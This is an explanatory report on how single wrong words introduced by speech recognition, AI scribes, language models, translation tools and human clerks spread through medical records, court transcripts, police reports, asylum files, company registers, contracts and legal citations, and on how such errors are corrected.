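A record also contains lists of the patient's diagnoses, medicines and allergies, which carry over from one visit to the next. A wrong word in one of these lists has wider effects than the same word in a paragraph, because software uses the lists too.

In a dictation example from the Joint Commission, a doctor said "Allergies: Sulfa" and then "next", apparently to move to the next item, and the software wrote "Allergies: Xopenex". Sulfa drugs include several common antibiotics, while Xopenex is an inhaled asthma drug. If this entry reached the allergy list, prescribing software would warn doctors about an inhaler the patient can use safely and give no warning about sulfa antibiotics.

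A referral letter or discharge summary takes the error to another organisation, whose staff copy it into their own system. The first hospital can correct its own record, but it can't edit the copy. In Juno's case, even a prompt correction at Thomas Hospital would have helped only if somebody had also phoned the rehabilitation facility.

Billing can also spread an error. In the United States, coders turn the diagnoses and procedures in a note into standard codes, which go to the insurer. Birmingham Medical News warns that faulty transcripts can lead to wrong codes and refused payments. If software adds the doctor's signature automatically, the doctor may also struggle to show that they never meant what the transcript contains. A code is harder to question than a sentence because it has no context. For example, the code for a demyelinating disease would not show that the test result had once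 read "null demyelination".

### A screening invitation for a man without diabetes

Diagnosis codes can also trigger letters that no doctor decided to send. In England, screening services use the diagnoses in GP records to find people with diabetes and regularly invite them to have their eyes screened.

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who received one of these invitations. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His GP practice used Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that summarises incoming documents and suggests codes. The summary in his record left out the tonsillitis and described chest pain and probable angina, a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and a list of medicines with doses. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, "Health City".

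This case shows that an error can survive after a reviewer has found it. According to an NHS representative, the staff member who checked the summary noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The representative called this a one-off human error. Because the whole document was invented, the case doesn't show how often a single wrong word leads to a false invitation.

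The false diabetes entry presumably led to the invitation, which the man took for an administrative mistake. He happened to have a blood test the next day, where a nurse asked about his diabetes, and they looked through his record together. The address alone would have made almost any reader suspicious, but the screening service had no reason to look at it. If the word "diabetes" had been the summary's only error, the invitation would have looked the same and the cause would have been much harder to find.

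### Interpreters' errors and AI scribes

An error can also enter the conversation before the scribe processes it. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and Spanish-speaking patients or parents, and included 20 interpreter errors: nine omissions, seven substitutions and four additions. Three medical students acted them out, and the researchers ran the recordings through two unnamed commercial scribes in August 2025.

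One scribe carried 11 of the interpreter's 20 errors into its notes, and the other carried 12. The biggest factor was whose words the interpreter had changed. The first scribe carried over 8 of the 10 changes to the patient's words and 3 of the 10 changes to the clinician's. The second carried over all 10 changes to the patient's words and 2 of the 10 to the clinician's.

| Original words | Interpreter's version | First scribe's note | Second scribe's note |
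|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: throat itches | Throat burns | Burning | Burning |
| Patient: three months ago | More than three months ago | Over three months | More than three months |
| Patient: coughs at night and wheezes | Coughs at night | Cough and wheezing | Cough only |
| Clinician: any black stools or bright red blood? | Any bright red blood? | Denies both | Denies both |
| Clinician: Tylenol every 6 hours | Every 4 hours | Every 6 hours | Every 6 hours |

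The scribes received audio in both languages. The wheezing in the first scribe's note evidently came from the patient's Spanish, because the interpreter never mentioned it. More often the notes followed the English, whether it came from the clinician or the interpreter. The researchers saw only the finished notes, so they couldn't tell whether the software had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it and then used the English instead.

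The painkiller instruction counts as a success for both scribes because they recorded the clinician's interval of six hours, but the interpreter had told the patient four. The dose was two extra-strength tablets, which normally contain 500 mg each. Taken every six hours, that comes to 4 grams a day, the usual maximum for an adult. Taken every four hours, it comes to 6 grams, which can damage the liver. A doctor who later reads the note will find a safe instruction and no sign that the patient heard a different one, whereas someone might have noticed the interpreter's error if the scribe had copied it.

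When asked about stools, the patient answered "No" only to red blood, but both notes also recorded a denial of black stools, which can be a sign of bleeding in the stomach. The researchers counted this and a similar invented denial about hearing as carried-over errors. If they had not, the totals would have been 45% and 55%.

Because the 55% is based on only 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to about three quarters. A single error changes the result for patients' or clinicians' speech by ten percentage points. The difference between the two kinds of speech is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from only five scripts and one set of actors. The products have probably also changed since then.

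### Language models that read the record

Copying preserves a wrong word exactly. A language model that reads the record may drop it, repeat it or build on it.

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented test, sign or disease, and gave them to six models. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives "serum neurostatin" and "cardiac spiral sign" as examples. The models elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt designed to discourage this lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference.

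GPT-5, a newer model, did no better by default. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), it adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs. A single warning prompt cut that to 7.67%. GPT-5 could therefore detect most of the false details, but it usually didn't reject them without the warning.

The warning would probably help much less with an ordinary single-token error. A model with enough medical knowledge can reject "serum neurostatin" because it doesn't exist, but it can't reject 80 units of insulin on the same grounds, because that is a real dose.

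In a third study, the same group took real discharge notes, inserted one false recommendation into each, and asked 20 models to identify any incorrect information. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted almost 47% of the false recommendations in discharge notes but only 9% of false claims from Reddit. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

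The researchers conclude that confident clinical language makes the models more likely to accept false claims. That may be right, but the claims also differed. The Reddit posts contained well-known health myths, which were probably corrected many times in the models' training data, while the discharge notes contained newly invented claims. A fairer test would put the same claim in both settings. Larger models accepted fewer false claims. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports average acceptance above 45% for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and typically below 25% for those with more than 30 billion.

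These experiments mostly involved asking models for judgements. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested something closer to daily use, in which one model reads what another has written. They took real hospital records that predated AI drafting and had a model rewrite a passage in two versions, identical except that one mentioned a possible extra diagnosis that nothing in the record supported. Another model then summarised the patient's stay from each version.

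The main model, Gemma 4 26B, repeated the extra diagnosis in 24.6% of its summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it was unrelated, though chance could explain the difference. The rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The summaries almost always kept the diagnosis as a possibility and presented it as confirmed in at most 0.6% of cases. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change.

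Most of the unsupported diagnoses disappeared. A summary of a hospital stay includes only what seems important, so it often omits a possibility mentioned in passing. A good summary should include doses and firmly stated diagnoses, so a single-token error in one would probably survive far more often. A doctor on the team reviewed 24 of the inserted diagnoses and considered only 14 unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the doctor thought five of the seven would likely lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

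Liu and colleagues also added AI summaries of earlier notes to the records, as a hospital would if it filed such summaries routinely. When these made up half of the record, the next summary scored 0.43 to 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than when that half was boilerplate or snippets copied from earlier notes. Having a model reword copied notes without changing their content had no measurable effect, so the harm came from the content of the AI summaries, not their style. The loss was small, about half as large as the variation between two runs of the same model, but it came from one round of summarizing, and a real record could go through many.

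### Why corrections lag behind copies

People can copy a sentence without judging whether it is true, but to correct it, someone must doubt it, find the source, have the authority to change the record and know where the copies are. Steinkamp and colleagues warn that errors can spread until they are impossible to correct, because there are too many copies and the software has no way to mark a statement as wrong.

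A signed note is a legal document, so it is usually corrected by adding a dated amendment and leaving the original readable. This preserves the history of who knew what and when, but anyone who copies from the original without opening the amendment copies the error. A search for the incorrect phrase will find exact copies but may miss versions that a doctor or language model has reworded.

Some clinicians leave the next reader to correct the errors in a note. The Joint Commission quotes a disclaimer, found in some records, that speech recognition may have substituted wrong words and that the reader should "recognize, using context, where substitutions have occurred". Context can expose a nonsensical phrase, but it would not have helped the staff who received an order for 80 units.

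Steinkamp and colleagues would replace the series of separate notes with shared documents that staff edit in place, with a history of every change. One correction would then reach everyone who uses the document. A mistaken edit would reach everyone as well, and letters already sent to other organisations would stay as they were. (One of the three, Subha Airan-Javia, is affiliated with a health software company.)

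Patients are often the first to notice these errors. *Physicians' Perspectives on a Multi-Dimensional Model* cites research in which patients reviewing their records found a mistake in one chart in five and considered 40% of the mistakes serious. Many of these concerned diagnoses. Grattan and colleagues cite figures of up to 25%. These rates are far below the 86% that the reviewer found in intensive care notes, partly because the notes differ and partly because patients can't usually tell that a ventilator setting is out of date. They can much more easily spot a record that lists a disease they don't have, a drug they have never taken or an operation on the wrong knee.

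Federal law gives American patients the right to ask a provider to amend their records. The prover must answer within 60 days, with one possible extension of 30. It can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete, though the patient may then add a statement of disagreement. It can also refuse if another organisation created the entry, unless that organisation is no longer available to amend it. A patient who finds a copied error may therefore have to trace it back to the hospital where it began. If that hospital accepts the amendment, it must make reasonable efforts to inform anyone the patient names and anyone else it knows may rely on the error.

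In Britain, data protection law gives patients the right to have inaccurate data corrected, normally within a month. The organisation must also tell those it has sent the data to about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Neither country's law gives patients a right to have a doctor's opinion deleted just because they disagree with it, and a diagnosis that later proved wrong usually stays in the record as an account of what the doctor thought at the time. A word that software dropped or mistranscribed is different, because no doctor held the resulting opinion. But it is hard for the patient to prove the error, particularly if the practice has already deleted the recording.

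## Wrong words in court transcripts, police reports and translated testimony

Wrong words persist in medical records largely because people keep copying them. In court, they persist because the rules require later readers to rely on the written version. Appeal judges read a transcript of the trial instead of hearing the witnesses again, and where it differs from what people said in the courtroom, the transcript prevails unless somebody gets it corrected.

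The transcript gets this authority from a certificate. The *Indiana Rules of Appellate Procedure* require the court reporter to sign a certificate that the transcript is correct. Federal law treats a certified transcript as correct until someone shows otherwise. Like a doctor signing a clinical note, the reporter vouches for the text, and the signature's reliability depends on whether the signer has read it.

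### How people and software make transcripts

| Method | Capturing the speech | Producing the text | What remains to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stenographic | A reporter in the room types shorthand on a machine | Software converts the shorthand to English, and the reporter corrects it | The shorthand notes, often with a backup recording |
| Recorded | Microphones | A typist listens and types | The recording |
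| AI-assisted | Microphones | A speech recogniser writes a draft, and a person corrects it | The recording |

Stenographers can take down more than 225 words a minute and aim for 99% accuracy, according to ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI* (2024). A page of transcript has roughly 250 words, so 99% accuracy would leave two or three wrong words on each page before proofreading. Kristin Anderson, then president of the National Court Reporters Association, told the magazine that when she is unsure what she heard, she can ask the speaker to repeat it, which nobody can do with a recording a month later.

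Human court reporters still make mistakes. Lorek's *Brace for Transcript Errors?* describes one in Nevada who turned "countermotion to compel" into "a motion from hell", an error any lawyer would spot. In *Jeremy Wayne Mills v. The State of Texas* (2020), an appeal court barred a reporter from sitting until she filed an overdue record. Five days later she filed five volumes containing untranslated shorthand, and the court ordered her to proofread the record and file it again.

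### Tests of court reporters and speech recognisers

The best-known test of court reporters' accuracy suggests that certification is a poor guide to how well they transcribe some speakers. In *Testifying While Black* (2019), Taylor Jones, Jessica Kalbfeld and colleagues played recorded sentences of African American English to 27 court reporters in Philadelphia. Certification requires at least 95% accuracy, but the reporters transcribed only 82.9% of the words and 59.5% of the full sentences correctly, and 31% of their transcriptions changed who did what, when or where. One reporter transcribed "He don't be in that neighborhood" as "We going to be in this neighborhood", which changes the person and removes the negation.

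The reporters heard the sentences without the context of a trial and couldn't ask anyone to repeat them, so they may do better in court. When asked to paraphrase what they had heard, they did so correctly only about a third of the time, a problem that more careful typing wouldn't have fixed.

Software also did worse with Black speakers in the 2020 test by Koenecke and others. Poor audio increases errors for all speakers. Debbie Loakes, a phonetician in Melbourne, compared several recognisers in 2024 on a clear recording and on an indistinct one like those police get from hidden microphones. Some made no errors on the clear recording. On the indistinct one, the best recogniser, Whisper, got only half the speech right. When she tried it again two months later, it transcribed more of the speech but also got more of it wrong.

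Body-camera audio is usually in between, and its quality depends on who is speaking. In 2023 Anjalie Field and colleagues tested recognisers on footage of American traffic stops. After extra training on such footage, the recognisers had word error rates of 12% to 13% for the officers and 44% to 49% for the people they had stopped. The officer wears the microphone, which probably accounts for much of the difference. Newer recognisers are likely to do better with both, but the driver will still be further from the microphone.

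None of these tests reports separately how many errors changed a single word.

### Speeches under the wrong name

On 23 July 2026 the Indiana Court of Appeals decided *Williams v. State*, the appeal of a man sentenced to 40 years for selling drugs to a buyer who died of an overdose. In a footnote, the court complained that the trial transcript was "far from the best". It listed typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony, questions or an objection; wrong names for witnesses and lawyers; and three passages attributed to the wrong speaker. Simple Justice's *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?* (2026) quotes the footnote at length.

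| Passage | Speaker in the transcript | Probable speaker | Why the name matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A motion | The trial court | The prosecution | A judge rules on motions and doesn't normally make them |
| An objection | The bailiff | Williams | Defendants usually can't appeal on a point unless they objected at the trial |
| The closing argument | The trial court | The prosecution | The judge appears to argue for a conviction |

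Each of these is a single-token error, since replacing one name would fix it, but it attributes everything that follows to the wrong speaker. That is a serious error even if every word of the closing argument is transcribed correctly. Word error rate normally excludes speaker labels, so a transcript with this error could still score a perfect 0%.

Software that works out who is speaking, a task called diarization, first cuts the recording into stretches of speech. It then measures the voice in each stretch and groups those that sound alike, which gives "Speaker 1", "Speaker 2" and so on. Finally, a person or another program attaches names to the groups. If two lawyers sound similar or talk over each other, some of their words can land in the wrong group, and one mistake at the last step puts an entire group under the wrong name. Prevail's *The Attribution Error an Indiana Judge Flagged* (2026)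 points out that software tends to guess in such moments where a person might flag the doubt. Prevail, which sells transcription, records each remote participant on a separate channel, so there is much less to guess. (It also writes that the Indiana errors weren't about what people said, but the footnote begins with typing errors that changed the meaning.)

The court inferred from the kinds of errors that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript. It named no tool, and a tired person could also type the wrong label. Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026) says the reporter almost certainly used speech recognition for a draft and failed to correct it, and objects to calling this generative AI. The distinction is blurry because recognisers such as Whisper contain a language model that writes the text. The reporter was responsible for the draft,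 whatever produced it. Language Log attributes the decision to Judge Jeffrey Marchal, but 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* attributes it to Judge Paul Felix.

The court found that it could still review the case, but judges can only make allowance for errors they notice. Here they could tell the transcript was wrong because a bailiff wouldn't object to evidence. If the transcript had attributed one prosecution witness's answer to another, they might not have noticed anything odd.

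### "Do I need" and "But I need"

A ruling in a federal case in Michigan the month before depended on a single word. Police had interviewed a man named Smith the day after arresting him, and prosecutors eventually charged him with sexually exploiting children. American police must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer, and if they carry on, the prosecution generally can't use the answers to prove its case. An AI-generated transcript had Smith saying, "But I need to have an attorney here." Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard Smith ask, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn't Impact Court Ruling* (2026) reports that Berg found no clear request for a lawyer and refused to exclude the interview.

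The transcript's wording would have given the defence a much better argument. The difference is one short word at the start of the sentence, which also changes the punctuation. The government had supplied the transcript only to help listeners follow the audio, and no court reporter had checked it. Patrice (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, argues that having an independent reporter check the transcript could save judges and lawyers time. He also thinks the law is more at fault, for demanding such exact phrasing from a frightened person.

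Transcripts typed by people cause the same trouble. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Louisiana declined to hear the case of Warren Demesme, who had told detectives to "just give me a lawyer dog". One justice wrote that "lawyer dog" was ambiguous. A comma after "lawyer", which the typist decides whether to add, would have shown that Demesme was calling the detective "dog".

### Rules for AI-assisted transcripts

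On 4 December 2026 the Supreme Court of Texas ruled that lawyers there may use transcripts of recorded depositions even if no certified court reporter prepared them. (A deposition is sworn testimony that lawyers take before trial.) Patrick Hughey, who was suing a construction company over his dismissal, had a company representative's deposition recorded on Zoom. A service called Skribe produced the transcript with speech recognition and an uncertified human transcriptionist. The witness read it, made some corrections and certified it. The trial court still threw out the transcript because it agreed with the company that state law required a certified reporter.

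Chief Justice Blacklock (2026), in *In re Patrick Hughey*, rejected that reading of the law but did not rule on whether Skribe's method is reliable, because the company had never questioned the transcript's accuracy. A court can still order, for good cause, that a certified reporter transcribe the recording again. The objecting party must first show that the method or the transcript is unreliable, and showing only that software was used isn't enough.

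This means the person harmed by a wrong word has to find it. If a deposition was recorded, that person can play back the recording, but a purely stenographic deposition may leave only shorthand notes. If the reporter misheard "fifteen" as "fifty", the notes will have "fifty" too.

The Minnesota Legislature's draft bill *Human Oversight in Creation of Official Verbatim Court Records* would instead require a qualified court reporter to check and certify any official record made with AI, and to name the tool in the certificate. Naming the tool would have settled the argument over the Indiana transcript. The bill would also give the version a person has verified precedence over any "AI-generated output, transcript, or recording" that differs from it. That makes sense for a rough draft, but read literally, the clause could also put the reporter's text above a recording that proves it wrong.

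In England, cost is the main reason for trying AI. A transcript of a criminal hearing can take weeks and cost hundreds or thousands of pounds, which keeps many victims from finding out exactly what people said in court. New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026) reports that in April the justice minister, Sarah Sackman, announced research into whether the ministry's tool, Justice Transcribe, can produce transcripts to the required standard. The Law Society wants courts to keep the audio so that people can check the transcripts. A cheap transcript with a few wrong words may well be better for a victim than no transcript, but an appeal court needs a more accurate one.

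### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

No judge is listening when a police report is made, and the report influences a case much earlier than a trial transcript does. Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion* summarises an article by law professor Andrew Ferguson, who points out that the report is often the only official account of an incident. Prosecutors and judges use it to decide on charges, detention and plea bargains. Most American criminal convictions come from guilty pleas, so in many cases no witness testifies and no court reporter takes anything down.

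Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, launched a tool called Draft One in April 2024 to write police reports. Speech recognition software transcribes the audio from the officer's camera, and a language model from OpenAI turns the transcript into a narrative in the officer's voice. At launch, Draft One used only the audio, so a silent shove or a hand moving towards a waistband would appear in the draft only if somebody mentioned it. The software leaves bracketed gaps for such details. The officer fills them in or deletes them, edits the text and confirms that it is accurate. Departments can also set the software to insert obvious errors that the officer must remove.

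A doctor checking an AI scribe's draft took part in the conversation it describes, but a police officer may have missed much of what the camera recorded. In August 2024 the Associated Press described a sergeant in Oklahoma City whose draft included the colour of a car, which he didn't remember hearing another officer mention. The detail was useful, but if the speech recogniser had misheard the colour, he could not have caught the error from memory.

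Some errors have already got through. In September 2024 the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI. Its memo mentioned an otherwise excellent report that referred to an officer who hadn't been at the scene. Such an error, a wrong name or at least a wrong attribution, is hard to spot because the report reads normally. When a police department in Heber City, Utah, was trying out AI report writers, *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background, and the resulting report described an officer turning into a frog. These anecdotes don't show how often Draft One gets a word wrong.

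To trace an error in a finished report, investigators need the recording, the software's first draft and the final version. Suppose a man says "I didn't hit him" on the recording, but the report has "I hit him". If the first draft also lacks "didn't", the software dropped it and the officer missed the error. If the first draft has the word, the officer removed it, which would be far more serious. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One did not keep the first draft. An Axon product manager had said this was deliberate and would spare customers "disclosure headaches". Without the draft, an officer questioned in court can blame the software, and the defence can't easily prove otherwise.

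Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when they use AI to write a report, and to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. Reviewers can use the draft to tell whether the AI or the officer introduced an error, but they can find the error only by checking the recording.

### A changed pronoun in an asylum claim

Translation adds a step at which a word can change, and the change is usually hard to find in American court transcripts. When a witness testifies through an interpreter, the court reporter normally records only the interpreter's English. If the witness says "she" and the interpreter says "he", even a perfectly accurate transcript will have "he".

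Pronouns are especially prone to error because some languages leave out information that others require. Spanish speakers often drop the subject and let the verb ending show who acted. "Lo maté" means "I killed him", while "lo mató" means that he, she or a formally addressed "you" killed him. A speech recogniser that transcribes "mató" as "maté" turns a statement about somebody else into a confession. Even when the transcript is right, the translator has to choose between "he" and "she" from context. The same problem arises in Persian, which has one pronoun for both. Software that translates one sentence at a time may have no context to go on and will then pick the likelier word.

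In asylum cases the applicant's account is often the main evidence, and American law allows a judge to doubt an applicant's credibility over inconsistencies that aren't central to the claim. Rest of World reported in 2023 on a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan who had said in interviews that she went through an event alone. Her written statement seemed to place other people there, and a judge rejected her claim. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who reviewed the papers, found that an automated tool had apparently changed "I" to "we".

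The Guardian described another case that year, in which a woman had called her abuser "mi jefe", a colloquial way of saying "my father". The phrase was translated literally as "my boss". That changed a claim about violence at home into one about an employer, and she was denied asylum. The newspaper also reported that software had translated people's names as months of the year.

These accounts come from translators who work with refugees and see the cases that went wrong, so they can't show how common such errors are. Current software is surely better than it was, though it has probably improved less for Pashto than for Spanish, because there is much less Pashto text to train on.

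In a Kansas criminal case, the same kind of error helped the defendant. In 2017 a state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, for permission to search his car. The software produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I find the car?" because "buscar" means to search *for* something. The right verb was "registrar". The trooper found about 14 pounds of cocaine and methamphetamine. In 2018 a federal judge ruled that the driver hadn't clearly consented and excluded the drugs from evidence. Interpreters could tell the court what the driver had been asked because a recording of the exchange had survived.

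### Correcting the record

A deposition is the easiest of these documents to correct, because the witness can read it while the conversation is fairly fresh. In American federal civil cases, a witness who asks for a review before the deposition ends has 30 days to list changes and give reasons, on what lawyers call an errata sheet. Some courts distrust substantive changes, since a witness could use them to take back a damaging answer. In *Thorn v. Sundstrand* (2000), the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to let witnesses contradict the transcript unless the change could plausibly be correcting a transcription error, "such as dropping a 'not'". But if a witness changes "I did know about the defect" to "I did not know about the defect", the recording would show whether the reporter missed the word or the witness now regrets the answer, while the errata sheet would look the same either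 way.

After a trial, the lawyers can agree on a correction to the transcript or ask the trial judge to make one. Federal rules leave disputes about what happened in the courtroom to that judge, who was there. The lawyers may be less help because, as Simple Justice points out, many don't remember exactly who said what, and a defendant often has a new lawyer for the appeal who never heard the testimony.

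The audio needed to check a transcript can be hard to get. In *Cadle Co. v. Dennis* (Garza, 2007), a company doubted a bankruptcy transcript and asked for the court reporter's backup tapes. A district court refused, and the company appealed. The Chicago appeals court had held in 2000 that such tapes are not open court records unless there is some reason to distrust the transcript. That rule protects reporters from speculative requests, but when a transcript omits a "no" and the sentence is still grammatical, there is no reason to distrust it until somebody has heard the tape.

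Suing the reporter is unlikely to help. In *Hampton v. Segura*, a woman offered statements from people who had been in the courtroom, and excerpts from her own arguments, to show that a transcript was inaccurate. The appeal court accepted that the reporter's work was "less than perfect" but held that nobody has a constitutional right to a "totally accurate transcript".

Once the audio is gone, a stenographer's notes may still show a typing error, though not a mishearing. A transcript that software drafted from a recording has no such notes, so people have to rely on memory. Appeal rules allow them to reconstruct a missing passage that way, but memory isn't always enough. ABA Journal describes an Ohio case in which the court switched on its recorder only after cross-examination had begun, and a North Carolina case in which the equipment failed during a victim's testimony. Both defendants got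 new trials. Those courts could see that testimony was missing, but a single wrong word leaves no gap in a transcript, so an appeal court would have no reason to order anything.

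## Wrong words in orders, contracts and court filings

A wrong word in a court order, a public register or a contract can take effect before anyone checks it. In 2009, one missed letter destroyed an engineering company in Wales, though AI was not involved.

### Taylor & Son and Taylor & Sons

On 28 January 2009 the High Court ordered the winding up of Taylor and Son Limited, a Manchester company. The order gave the right name but no company number. According to *Sebry v. Companies House & Anr* (Edis, 2015), the judgment in the later lawsuit, staff of the Official Receiver, who handles insolvencies, were the first to confuse the company with another. That same day they phoned Philip Sebry, managing director of the unrelated Taylor and Sons Limited, and told him his company was in liquidation. He protested, his solicitor cleared up the mistake, and the Official Receiver's office agreed to pay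 the solicitor's fees. Companies House, which keeps the register of British companies, then received the order, still without a number.

On 20 February Philip Davies, an examiner there with 33 years' experience, recorded the order against Taylor and Sons. A 2003 policy told examiners to reject orders without a company number, but Davies thought it was training material. He estimated that 40% to 60% of winding-up orders arrived without a number. He and his colleagues looked up the company's name instead, and none of the witnesses knew of an earlier case in which that had gone wrong. Davies processed about 200 documents that day, roughly one every two minutes. The two companies' names were nearly identical, and errors of this kind were so rare that he had little reason to expect one.

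The company's accountant noticed the entry on Monday 23 February, and Companies House removed it from its website that afternoon. But Companies House also sold its data in three daily feeds to firms such as Experian and Equifax, most of which passed it on to their own clients. Those firms had received the false entry on Saturday 21 February, and no automatic process sent them the correction.

| Where the false entry appeared | When Companies House corrected it |
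|---|---|
| Its own website | 23 February, by 2.39 pm |
| Daily Directory Update | 10 March |
| Daily Liquidation Update | Not while the company was trading |
| Time Critical Daily Update | Not while the company was trading |

The last two feeds had no way of altering an entry, so they showed a liquidation until the company really did fail.

The credit agency Graydon got its data from a firm that bought two of these feeds. Graydon corrected its full report on Taylor and Sons, but the judge thought it had probably already issued a one-page alert. Sebry testified that a manager at Corus, the steelmaker that was his largest customer, had this alert in early March. Many suppliers never saw the register or a credit report and acted on a rumour they had heard.

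Suppliers that had often let the company take up to 90 days to pay now demanded all their money at once. One refused to sell it work gloves, which the men needed to do their jobs, until it had settled its whole account. By 4 March the company's debt to suppliers had fallen to about £1.02 million, from an average of £1.76 million in three earlier accounts. Its financial controller identified about £794,000 in payments that it had made only because suppliers were demanding them. That was more than the £750,000 by which the bank had formally raised the company's borrowing limit the day before the false entry. The bank refused to lend any more, and the company went into administration, a form of insolvency, on 9 April.

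Correcting the website couldn't undo this, because Companies House didn't know who had read the entry or heard about it. Writing to every supplier might have spread the rumour to people who hadn't heard it. A letter of apology from Companies House reached Sebry around 18 March, after Corus had ended the relationship. He forwarded it to Corus, commenting that it was "a bit academic now".

Edis found that the error had caused the company to enter administration, and that the registrar has a duty to take reasonable care not to register a winding-up order against the wrong company. The registrar owes this duty only to that company, so suppliers who cancelled profitable contracts and employees who lost their jobs would have great difficulty claiming. The duty also doesn't include checking information that other people supply, so it would not have helped the company if the order itself had wrongly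 named "Taylor and Sons" and Davies had copied it faithfully. Olswang's *Registrar of Companies owes duty of care*, a law firm's summary, adds that the ruling wouldn't necessarily cover less harmful mistakes, such as recording a company secretary against the wrong company.

Sebry claimed £8.8 million. According to the BBC's *Taylor & Sons 'spelling mistake' court battle settled*, Companies House began an appeal but settled confidentially before the hearing, so the amount it paid is unknown and the Court of Appeal never ruled on the duty. Companies House has since begun enforcing its rule about company numbers, which are a second identifier, like a child's weight beside a dose.

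### How courts repair a wrong word

The winding-up order against Taylor and Son contained no wrong word, so there was nothing in it to correct. A wrong word in an order is usually easy to fix. Under the English "slip rule", a judge can correct an accidental slip in an order at any time. Rule 60(a) of the American Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives federal judges a similar power, though they need the appeal court's permission once an appeal is under way.

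A correction under the slip rule has to restore what the judge originally decided. If a judge rules that a defendant may not contact a witness, but the written order leaves out "not", the judge can put the word back. The rule doesn't allow a judge to add "not" because he or she permitted contact and later regretted it.

A contract is harder to correct because it has at least two parties, who may disagree about what they meant. English courts can correct a contract by interpreting it if it is clear that something has gone wrong with the language and clear what a reasonable reader would understand the parties to have meant. The House of Lords applied this test in *Chartbrook v Persimmon* (2009). American courts also correct obvious clerical mistakes, which they often call scrivener's errors.

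In *Fitzgerald v Masters* (1956), a contract for the sale of an interest in a farm adopted a set of standard conditions "so far as they are inconsistent" with the contract, in effect omitting a "not". Read literally, the clause included only the conditions that contradicted the contract. The High Court of Australia read "inconsistent" as "consistent", because the literal meaning was absurd and the intended one was obvious.

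A supply contract might omit the "not" from the intended clause "The supplier may not end this agreement in the first year." The clause would still make sense, because many contracts let a supplier leave early. A court that looks only at the contract and its commercial background would probably see no mistake, and would enforce the clause as written.

The customer could still ask the court to correct the document, a remedy called rectification in England and reformation in the United States. The customer would have to prove that both sides had agreed on a one-year commitment and that, by mistake, the contract did not record it. English courts normally ignore negotiations when they interpret a contract, but they consider them when deciding whether to rectify one. An email in which the supplier agreed to stay for a year might well be enough, especially if an earlier draft contained the "not".

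American courts generally require "clear and convincing" proof, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If only the customer thought the "not" was there, the claim will usually fail unless the supplier knew about the mistake and kept quiet. Courts also protect outsiders who bought rights under the contract in good faith. When software drafts a contract from a phone call, the recording and the first draft may be the only proof of what the parties agreed, so it makes sense to keep both.

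Judges are more reluctant to correct statutes, because changing the law is the legislature's job. A 2005 American law on class actions allowed parties to request certain appeals "not less than 7 days" after a court's order. Read literally, this made them wait a week and set no deadline. Congress evidently meant to give them at most seven days. Deleting "not" would almost have fixed the text.

The federal appeals courts in Denver and San Francisco read "less" as "more". Several San Francisco judges objected that the words were clear and that Congress could correct its own mistake. The appeals court in Chicago also declined to change the wording. A waiting period with no deadline is odd but not as plainly absurd as the clause in the farm contract. Congress changed the wording to "not more than 10 days" in 2009.

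### Invented cases and altered quotations

A lawyer who finds an error in a brief or other court filing can file a correction without relying on these doctrines, but finding the error is harder. The best-known errors in AI-drafted filings are much larger than one word. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

One of the fakes, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, spread much like the false liquidation. The judge attached a copy to his ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how the two main American legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, took in the fake case's full text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. Within a few days both had replaced the text with an image.

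*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) presents a benchmark of citation errors that includes both invented cases and smaller corruptions of real ones. An invented case can't be repaired by changing one word, but several of the smaller corruptions are single-token errors. The table uses the paper's examples, except for the volume number, which is hypothetical.

| Error | Correct text | Corrupted text | How to find it |
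|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong party names | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338 | *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | Look up the citation and compare the names |
| Wrong volume | 15 F.3d 1338 | 16 F.3d 1338 | Look up the citation and compare the names |
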